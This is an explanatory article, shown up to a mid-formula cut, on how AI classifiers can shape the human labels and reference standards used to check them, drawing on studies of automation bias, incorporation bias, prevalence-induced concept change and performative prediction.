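# Circular oversight: when AI classifiers shape the human concepts used to check them

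## What does it mean for a classifier to define a human concept?

A classifier assigns a case to a category, or gives it a score that determines the category. Hospitals use classifiers to sort scans into diseased and healthy, lenders to sort applicants by how likely they are to repay, and websites to pick out abusive comments. To find out whether a classifier works, its developers usually compare its output with people's judgements of the same cases. The comparison is informative as long as those people would have made the same judgements if the classifier had never existed. Oversight becomes circular when the classifier has changed the judgements used to check it.

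Suppose a clinic buys a scan reader, a program that scores each lung scan from 0 to 100 and counts any score above 70 as disease. In the first year, the clinic tests it on 100 scans. The doctors look at the same scans without seeing the scores and find disease in 20. The reader also flags 20, including 15 of the doctors' 20. The reader and the doctors therefore agree on 90 scans (15 diseased, 75 healthy) and disagree on 10.

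In the second year, the clinic shows doctors the score before they open the scan. Suppose the doctors review the same 100 scans again, having forgotten them. They now side with the reader on six of the ten disputed scans, changing three to "diseased" and three to "healthy", so agreement rises from 90 to 96. In the third year, the clinic changes its diagnostic rule so that a patient has the disease if the score is above 70. Agreement is now 100 out of 100, as it would be even if the reader assigned scores at random.

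Nobody has changed the software in those three years, but the doctors have changed their minds on six scans and now agree with it. The agreement figure is 96 whether the software was right or wrong about those scans, so it doesn't show whether the diagnoses improved. If the software was right about all six, the second year's diagnoses are better than the first year's. If it was wrong about all six, the doctors have picked up its mistakes.

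Real evaluations have this problem too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on the dangers of using large language models to grade other systems' work, needed trustworthy code-quality scores for 54 directories. Humans scored 15 of them. The researchers calibrated a model against human scores and used it to score the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of this benchmark therefore measures agreement with a model, which is the practice it argues against, and that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

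### Three routes to the circle

The clinic's second year shows the simplest route, in which the labeller sees the classifier's output. A label is the category that someone records for a case, for use in training or testing a classifier. It is an assisted label if that person has seen the classifier's output and an independent label if they have not. The six scans are only an illustration, and finding out how far AI suggestions sway people requires experiments.

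A classifier can also change the evidence when doctors act on its output. Suppose the clinic starts early treatment for everyone the reader flags, and the treatment works. If the clinic later checks the reader by counting who fell ill, few of the flagged people will be sick, and the reader's correct flags will look like false alarms. This can happen even if the person counting has never seen a score. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* makes the general point that a new predictive algorithm may change medical practice and with it the data. Using the altered data for training or testing creates a feedback loop.

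Actions also determine which cases anyone checks. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis in children. Surgeons confirmed appendicitis by seeing an inflamed appendix during the operation, so all 1,366 children in the study had had surgery. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without it. The sign looks worthless in these figures because children without the pain rarely had surgery, so the study mostly measured how surgeons choose their patients.

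In the clinic's third year, the rule defines the disease by the classifier's output, so the classifier determines who counts as having the disease even if it persuades no one. A doctor who thinks it has wrongly flagged a patient must still record the disease, because under the rule any diagnosis that contradicts the score is incorrect.

These routes are worth distinguishing because they call for different repairs. Hiding the score from the doctors would restore independent labels in the second year, but it would not help a clinic whose treatments have already changed who falls ill. Under the third year's rule, doctors could not make the diagnosis without seeing the score.

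### Constructs and the procedures that stand in for them

The clinic wants to know about the disease, which social scientists would call a construct. Creditworthiness and toxicity are constructs too. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) stress that nobody can observe such constructs directly. An institution has to infer them from things it can observe, and the procedure that stands in for the construct is its operationalisation. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. But people reoffend without getting caught, and police arrest people who have done nothing. Jacobs and Wallach argue that researchers and practitioners often treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing, which makes any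 mismatch hard to see.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) add a step between having a loose concept and measuring it. They first narrow the concept to an explicit definition, and only then build instruments to measure what the definition picks out. They count classifiers as instruments, along with the written guidelines that human labellers follow. In these terms, the clinic begins with two instruments for one construct, the doctors and the reader, and uses one to test the other. By the third year, one of the instruments has replaced the definition.

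A classifier can define a concept in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, its outputs influence which cases people place under the concept, but people could still in principle find it mistaken. In the stronger sense, its output settles whether a case belongs, so calling it mistaken no longer makes sense. Neither kind of defining is wrong in itself. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on AI measurement in economics, accepts that patterns a model discovers can inform how researchers define a construct. Philosophers of measurement have long asked when an instrument may legitimately become the definition of what it measures.

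The reference standard is the judgement or measurement that testers treat as correct. Machine-learning researchers usually call it ground truth. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) say this name is misleading because people build every such standard by making choices they could have made differently. For example, the compilers of a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms labelled those of unknown edibility as poisonous and kept no record of which they were. In a project to map terrain on Mars, a classifier reached 74% accuracy against a standard with 14 types of ground. After the investigators merged these into five types, a newly trained classifier reached 92% on the same pixels.

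Circular evaluation means testing a system against a standard that the system itself helped to produce. Human choices go into every standard, but they don't by themselves make an evaluation circular. The mushroom compilers made their choice without consulting any of the classifiers that researchers later tested on the data. Their standard may be poor, but no classifier gains from having shaped it. According to *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026), the usual assumption in supervised learning, the training of models on labelled examples, is that the target is specified independently of the learning process. The clinic's standard has lost that independence, which can happen however carefully people build a standard.

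### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier's output matches the reference standard. In the clinic's first year it is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when one category is rare. A reader that called every scan healthy would score 80% at this clinic. Kohn and colleagues point out that a test that is always negative is 99.9% accurate for a disease that one person in a thousand has.

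The F1 score avoids this by ignoring the cases that both sides call healthy. It combines precision (what share of the flagged scans the standard calls diseased) with recall (what share of the diseased scans the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the first year, precision and recall are both 15 out of 20, so F1 is 0.75. If the reader had flagged 30 scans to catch the same 15, precision would have dropped to 0.5 and F1 to 0.6. The reader that calls every scan healthy has an F1 of zero.

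Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, treats the classifier and the doctors as two raters and asks how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The doctors and the reader each call 20% of the scans diseased. If their calls were independent, they would both say "diseased" on 4% of scans (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "healthy" on 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% by chance. They actually agree on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

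| | Year 1: doctors label alone | Year 2: doctors see the score first | Year 3: the rule names the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say diseased | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Only the reader says diseased | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the doctors say diseased | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Both say healthy | 75 | 78 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

All three measures rise together. Kappa's correction doesn't prevent this, because it accounts only for the agreement two raters would reach if they ignored each other, and the second year's doctors are not ignoring the reader. No formula based only on these four counts can distinguish persuasion from independent agreement.

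### Incorporation bias

Diagnostic researchers call part of this problem incorporation bias, which occurs when the result of the test under study is included in the reference standard for that same test. Kohn and colleagues show that it raises both sensitivity and specificity relative to a study with an independent standard. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Their plainest example is a study that reported how well troponin T, a substance measured in the blood, predicts major cardiac events. These events included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin.

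Kohn and colleagues also list a subtler case, a study of a blood test for acute heart failure. Two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure without seeing the blood result, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues think this shows only that the two cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight. They make the same point about any study that uses the treating doctor's final diagnosis as its standard, because such a study measures how well the test predicts what doctors will conclude rather than whether the patient is ill.

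Sources differ slightly on what counts as incorporation bias. Kohn and colleagues include cases where an expert has seen the test result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls that diagnostic review bias and uses "incorporation" only when the test forms part of the standard. The original version of QUADAS, a checklist for judging diagnostic studies, also had a separate question for each (reproduced in *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?*). The narrower usage is more helpful here because it separates the clinic's second year from its third.

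Excluding a test from the standard used to judge it can make that standard less accurate. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* compared two ways of imaging the small bowel and, with no single proven standard available, relied on a panel of experts. Showing the panel the scans under test would make the scans look too accurate, but withholding them might lead the panel to the wrong diagnosis. A panel can give its opinion first without the scans and then again with them, but the planners judged this impractical for a study of that size.

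The direction of incorporation bias, which inflates results, is much clearer than its size in practice. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that several flaws distort accuracy studies, including checking only some of the patients. Incorporation bias was not among them, and the review found only limited evidence on the remaining sources. However, Kohn and colleagues note that a test looks worse than it is when the standard has errors unrelated to the test's own. The clinic's 90% may therefore have been too low. If the doctors then adopt the reader's errors, the bias reverses and the reader looks better than it is.

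### Labels that move for other reasons

Label drift is a change over time in which cases receive a given label, whatever the cause. Other writers use the term more narrowly. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, uses it only for a change in how common each label is, and calls a change in which label goes with which features "concept drift". *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) connects label drift with unstable human annotation. The choice of definition affects which changes a monitor detects. The clinic's doctors found disease in 20 scans in both the first and second years, but six patients had changed category. A monitor that tracked only the number of diagnoses would have missed those changes.

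Human concepts can change because people learn something, so drift alone doesn't prove that a classifier has interfered. Pathologists used to classify a certain thyroid tumour that stays inside a capsule as a cancer. *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)* (Wu and Hou, 2025) describes how a working group of 24 pathologists reviewed these tumours in 2016. The group looked at 109 patients with non-invasive tumours who had had only part of the thyroid removed and no radioactive iodine. After 10 to 26 years, all were alive and free of disease. Among 101 patients whose tumours had invaded the surrounding tissue, 12 had poor outcomes. The group dropped the word "carcinoma" for the non-invasive kind. Two later studies found spread in 6% of tumours that met the new criteria, and specialists tightened the criteria in response. A classifier trained on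 the old labels would have immediately become less accurate, even with no fault in how it worked. The patients' outcomes justified the change by serving as an outcome anchor, a later event that tests a label without relying on a labeller.

The world can change too. According to *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment*, after 2020 doctors might attribute certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays to COVID-19, when before they had attributed them to bacterial pneumonia.

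Even the mix of cases people see can change how they label them. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed people images of white blood cells and asked which were blast cells, an abnormal type that often points to leukaemia. Blast cells made up half of the first 120 images and a fifth of the next 240. When participants learned after every image whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call a cell a blast cell once blast cells became rare. This held for 25 novices and, more weakly, for 21 medical professionals. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. In an earlier experiment by Levari and colleagues, people who got no feedback shifted the opposite way, calling more purplish dots blue as blue dots became rare.

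Lyu and colleagues' study involved no AI advice, but they mention that in many large hospitals an automated image analyser does the first screening, so staff see a higher share of abnormal cells than the original samples contain. A classifier used this way might change how people label cells even if they never see its output. Their results suggest that this is most likely where staff soon find out whether their labels were right.

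## Do AI suggestions change how people label, and does the change last?

The clinic's doctors changed six of 100 diagnoses once they could see the reader's score. In real experiments, people have changed a far larger share of their labels, at least where the categories were vague.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during COVID-19. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes for these conversations, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and annotators ticked every theme they found in a quote. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme went into the reference standard if at least three of them ticked it. Including a partial repeat on conversations from Boston, the experiment involved 410 annotators (350 according to the published abstract)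 and over 7,000 annotations. The researchers preregistered it, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

A control group saw only the quotes. The other annotators also saw themes picked out by a large language model, usually GPT-4. Some saw the themes in a line headed "Suggested tags", some saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and some saw the suggested answers already highlighted on the form. In the control group, 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested were chosen by a majority. Among annotators who saw the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were shown. The share chosen unanimously also rose, from 8% in the five-person control group to 38% when the answers were highlighted.

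Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the human labels, as a developer would. GPT-4's labels stayed the same, but its average F1 was .47 against the control group's labels and .79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. The F1 of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rose from .44 to .79 when the labellers had seen Llama's suggestions. A developer would therefore have reported that the same model was fairly good if people had reviewed its labels, but poor if they had worked alone. The gain varied a lot between themes. GPT-4's F1 rose from .28 to .82 on trust and relationships with community organisations, but stayed at .81 on discussion of the post-pandemic future, where people and the model already mostly agreed.

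The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. Without suggestions, the annotators found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes. With GPT-4's suggestions in text form, they found it in 19, which made it as common a reason for getting vaccinated as "getting back to normal".

The majority vote of five gave so little protection because voting removes mistakes that people make separately, and here all five annotators had read the same suggestion. Suppose that each annotator, working alone, has a 30% chance of ticking a certain theme. The chance that at least three of five tick it is then about 16%. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 60%, the majority's chance rises to about 68%. The suggestion has doubled each person's chance of ticking the theme and made the standard about four times as likely to include it.

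The annotators who saw suggestions don't seem to have rushed. They spent 66 to 91 seconds on each New York quote, compared with 54 in the control group, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. They also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

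These results don't show that the assisted labels were worse. Twenty themes are a lot to keep in mind, and some of the 15 extra "data" labels may be cases that unassisted people overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model's labels reflected a different interpretation of some themes, and that the annotators moved towards it. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better (F1 of .62) than either model's matched those of unassisted people, which gives this some support. But two models could share an interpretation because it is a good one or because they learned from similar text, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

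The results also may not generalise, because the crowdworkers had no particular tie to the communities they were reading about, the task was deliberately ambiguous, and both models are now several generations old. A better model would presumably make better suggestions, which might give people more reason to accept them. Accepting more suggestions would not by itself mean that people had become worse at spotting the remaining mistakes.

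### Anchoring and automation bias

Psychologists have two standard explanations for why people go along with a suggestion. Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one hears, whoever gives it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an answer because it comes from an automated system. If anchoring is at work, it shouldn't matter much whether people think the suggestion came from a machine.

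In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, telling people that the suggestions came from AI apparently made no difference, because the overlap was above 80% with or without the note. The test wasn't very clean, though, since people who see unexplained "suggested tags" in an online job may well guess that they came from AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a better test in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw another answer and could change their own. The researchers varied both the real source of that answer and the source they gave participants, with 50 participants in each combination. The table gives the share of disagreements in which participants switched.

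| Real source of the answer | Participants believed it came from an AI | Participants believed it came from a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| Person | 32% | 11% |

Believing an answer came from an AI doubled or nearly tripled the rate of switching. On this task, at least, people responded to the supposed source as well as to the answer.

Judging whether a crowd of faces looks sad or happy is a matter of impression. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a definite right answer, which was to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each of 2,784 annotators saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly from an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Annotators caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken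 from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions count.

Some of the annotators had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those with a favourable view of it. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all wrong. Requiring people to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one made them reject fewer figures, including fewer correct ones.

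Every annotator in this experiment saw a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 69% who missed a typical rule-based error deferred to the AI and how many would have misread the table anyway. The finding about attitudes is better evidence of deference, because sceptics and enthusiasts faced the same tables. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may simply be more careful people, and fewer than half the annotators had taken the survey.

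### Expert readers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts, like crowdworkers, are swayed by wrong AI suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

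| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers graded most of the misleading cases incorrectly. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that the team had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced readers but was surprised that they also swayed the most experienced. The inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

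These radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong unaided. Difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large drop, unless those images happened to be much harder than the rest. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes two studies that included an unassisted comparison. In one, incorrect AI recommendations made clinicians choose antidepressants less accurately than at baseline. In the other, biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies, while people who got no recommendations made unbiased decisions.

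### When the AI is switched off

Everyone discussed so far could see the AI's suggestion while labelling, and the simplest explanation of their behaviour is deference. A person who defers still has their own judgement but reports the machine's. If that is all that happens, a clinic can undo the damage by hiding the score, and people will immediately go back to labelling as they did before.

The doctors could also lose skill from lack of practice. Without the AI, they would then miss more disease and raise more false alarms, mostly on hard cases. Or their concept of disease could change, so that they would tell scans apart as well as ever but draw the line between healthy and diseased in a new place. Their labels would then differ from the old standard only in the AI's direction, and the differences would show up on borderline scans the AI had never scored. A changed concept is a particular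 problem for evaluation, because the doctors would give the shifted labels in good faith and without seeing an AI score.

Vicente and Matute designed a task that helps tell these apart. Participants looked at images of imaginary tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an imaginary disease. The rule was that a patient had it if dark cells outnumbered light ones (half the participants learned the reverse). A pretend AI gave the right answer for every kind of image except those with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled as diseased.

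In their second experiment, 199 people recruited online classified 60 images, and about half of the participants had an AI's advice. Everyone then classified 25 more images without it. In the first part, people with the advice got 35% of the misleading images wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. In the second part, the figures were 18% and 5%. Just over half of the extra errors therefore disappeared when the advice was removed, as deference would predict, but the rest persisted.

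A third experiment found a more persistent effect. Each of 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, in one order or the other. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the misleading images while using it and 33% after it was turned off, which is not a statistically significant drop. Those who started alone made errors on 7%, then on 37% once the AI was turned on, so 40 images of successful practice gave them no visible protection.

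The pattern of errors suggests that working with the AI shifted where people drew the line between the two categories. An image with 60% dark cells is as far from the correct dividing line as one with 40%, and people working alone found the two about equally easy. Yet people who had started with the AI later misclassified only 1% of the images with 60% dark cells, compared with 33% of those with 40%. If they had become generally worse at the task, they should have made more errors on both. Vicente and Matute also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gives no answer and the AI had given no advice. People who had worked with the AI put an average of 3.72 of the five on the side its bias favoured, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet worked with it.

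This evidence isn't conclusive. Vicente and Matute suggest that people who have relied on advice may need time before they start looking carefully again. Someone who wasn't looking carefully, and relied on memories of what the AI had said about similar images, would also make errors in the AI's direction. That would be a kind of delayed deference, with no change in what the person thinks the disease is. Nobody asked the participants to state the rule afterwards, and quite possibly most could have done so correctly. About 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

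Vicente and Matute showed participants the unassisted images straight after the assisted ones in the same session, so their results cover only minutes, though they describe the influence as long-term.

Vicente and Matute's follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), tested whether a warning helps. In its last experiment, 243 people did a similar task, and a control group never had the AI. The pretend AI was now wrong about the images with 60% dark cells. A general warning that AI systems can be biased made little difference while the advice was on screen, with error rates of 32% with the warning and 35% without it. After the advice stopped, the rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it, compared with 6% in the control group.

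Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people kept afterward, because the unwarned group still differed significantly from the control group and the warned group no longer did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, which weakens this conclusion. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 198 people, is more encouraging because warned participants made significantly fewer errors overall. Neither experiment gives good evidence that the warning changed how people sorted the ambiguous, half-and-half images.

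### Judging before the AI answers

Glickman and Sharot had participants answer each case before seeing the AI's answer to it, so their first answer couldn't be a copy.

In the face experiment, 50 people called 53% of the groups of faces "more sad" when the true figure was 50%. The researchers trained a neural network on these judgements, and it called 65% of new groups more sad. Another 50 participants, who called 49.9% of the groups more sad at baseline, then did the task with the network as a partner. The share they called more sad in their first answers averaged 56.3% across six blocks and reached 61.4% in the last. When the partner's answers came from other people, who leaned less towards sadness than the network did, there was no detectable drift.

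The network exaggerated the original bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a bias of three percentage points towards "sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every image as "sad". If the images don't help predict the label, always choosing the more common label is right most often. This suggests that a loop between people and classifiers would exaggerate errors most for the vaguest constructs, where human labels start out noisiest.

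People can also become more accurate by working with a machine. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were drifting to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always correct, and people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 after they worked with it. Another overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and people's estimates rose by about two points. The improvement and the harm were about equally large relative to people's initial performance, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

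If a doctor at the clinic has spent the past year comparing diagnoses with the reader's, the reader may still have some influence on the doctor's label, for better or worse, even when the doctor can't see the scan's score. The usual definition would count that label as independent. Hiding the score would stop the doctors from copying it, but it might not bring back the standard they used in the first year.

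How long such an influence lasts is unknown. In the face and dot experiments, the AI kept answering between one judgement and the next, so participants' judgements had no chance to return to what they were before. Glickman and Sharot ran one test after the exposure had ended, using pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which had made 85% of them white men. Participants were asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards, while a control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. However, this test came immediately after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot leave the question of how long the effect lasts to further research.

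### Concepts that shift without any advice

People also change how they categorize things when nobody advises them. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed this in seven studies without AI. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the study. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". Students who saw a steady mix didn't change how they labeled the dots.

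Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the shift by telling participants that blue dots would become rarer, asking them to stay consistent, and offering $10 to the five most consistent people, but it appeared every time. When blue dots became more common instead, people grew stricter about what counted as blue. The shift also occurred with more complex concepts. In a study of 48 people, those for whom threatening faces became rare began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged non-threatening. In the last study, people played the part of an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals had become rare.

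A classifier that screens cases first, like the hospitals' blood-cell analysers, can change the mix in this way. If the clinic let its reader send obviously diseased scans straight to treatment, the doctors would see mostly healthy ones and might start to find disease in faint shadows they used to ignore. If the reader dismissed the obviously healthy scans instead, the doctors might become stricter about what counts as disease. The direction is hard to predict because feedback can reverse it, as Lyu and colleagues found with blood cells. The mix can change a lot. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, reports that cancer may be present in 0.5% of the images in a breast screening programme and is much more common among those that a first screening has marked as suspicious. It also found that the effects of prevalence and feedback in one run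 of images carried over into the next.

To measure the effect of AI advice, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same mix of cases without the advice. Otherwise, a shift in labels caused by the mix will look like an effect of the advice, or will hide a real one.

### What each design can detect

| Design | Can it detect deference? | Can it detect a changed concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues: separate groups label with and without suggestions | Yes, but it can't separate deference from useful reminders | No, because the suggestions never go away |
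| Beck and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues: everyone gets suggestions, some of them wrong | Only indirectly, because nobody works unassisted | No |
| Vicente and Matute: the AI is switched off and new borderline cases appear | Yes | Yes, over a few minutes, though delayed deference could look similar |
| Glickman and Sharot: people answer before they see the AI's answer | Yes, from how often they switch | Yes, as a drift in first answers, mostly while the AI is still in use |
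| Levari and colleagues: no advice, but the mix of cases changes | There is no advice to defer to | Yes, from the same stimuli early and late in the session |

The table leaves out loss of skill because none of these experiments could have detected it. Skills fade over months of disuse, and most of these participants worked for less than an hour, often on tasks they had only just learned. To detect it, researchers would have to test doctors unaided before an AI system is introduced, after they have used it for a long time, and again some weeks after it is switched off, and compare them with similar doctors who never had the system. If every round included borderline cases, researchers could also tell whether the doctors had become less accurate in general or had shifted their threshold towards the AI's.

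The closest thing to field evidence is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, summarised in Vicente and Matute (2026). Clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used and had begun to apply them. If they are right, hiding the model's output would not have reversed the change immediately.

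## What happens to the evidence when people act on a prediction?

Checking a classifier against deaths and recoveries avoids relying on labellers it may have influenced, because a patient is dead or alive whatever anyone thinks of the scan. But the prediction may still affect whether the patient lives, by changing how doctors treat them.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a serious infection, and a classifier flags 100 of them as likely to die. Under the usual care, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would die. The hospital could give the flagged patients an extra treatment that saves 30 of the 60 who would have died. Or it could decide they are beyond help and stop treating the infection, and then 20 of the 40 who would have survived would also die.

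| | Nobody acts on the flag | Flagged patients get extra treatment | Flagged patients lose treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Deaths among the 900 others | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Recall | 75% | 60% | 80% |

The classifier flags the same patients in every column, and nobody has mislabelled a death. Yet it appears to perform worst where using it saved 30 lives and best where using it led to 20 more deaths.

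A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it prevents the predicted outcome, and self-fulfilling if acting on it causes that outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a realistic example of a self-defeating prediction, in which a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate self-fulfilling predictions with models that predict death. A bleak forecast can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

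Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the self-defeating case with a published model that uses health records. They assumed that doctors treated some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that the treatment sometimes worked. The more often doctors acted and the better the treatment worked, the lower the model's AUC fell, although the model was no worse. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who didn't, with ties counting half. In further simulations, when the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the measured recall was off by about 40% of its true value and the measured precision by about 65%. The share of unflagged patients who stayed well was still accurate, because the simulated doctors acted only on alerts. In the table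 above, this share is 880 out of 900 in every column.

Doctors also learn from outcomes. If flagged patients keep recovering because they get early treatment, a doctor may conclude that the pattern on their scans is harmless. If flagged patients keep dying because treatment stops, the pattern will look deadlier than it is. These outcomes could therefore eventually change the doctors' independent labels too, though none of these studies tested that.

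### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a mathematical form. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologize" performs an action instead of describing one.

Machine learning normally assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D, which says how common each combination of features and outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ). Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution that results when people make decisions using that model. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

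PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a single case, with its features and outcome. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about that case, for example by squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened. E means the average over all cases. The parameters θ appear twice because the model being tested also affects the test data.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is graded on the data it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check because it involves only one model's data. To confirm that a model is optimal, one has to know what data every other model would produce.

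Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to patients. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a warning sign, and 70% of those with the sign deteriorate, compared with 30% of those without it. The model forecasts a risk of 50% plus θ for patients with the sign and 50% minus θ for the rest. Its forecasts are slightly self-fulfilling: each percentage point of θ raises the real rate by a fifth of a point for patients with the sign and lowers it by the same amount for the rest.

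Trained on old records, the model forecasts a 70% chance of deterioration for patients with the sign. Using it raises the real rate to 74%. After retraining, it forecasts 74% and the rate rises to 74.8%. Within a few more rounds, both settle at about 75%, and this is the stable model. To an evaluator who has only the latest records, the model looks perfect because it forecasts 75% and 75% of the patients deteriorate. The evaluator can't tell from those records that five of every 75 patients who deteriorated did so because of the forecast.

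The optimal model forecasts that about 83% of patients with the sign will deteriorate, and about 77% do. Its forecasts are exaggerated, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, not to whether the patients are better off.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

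ε < γ / β

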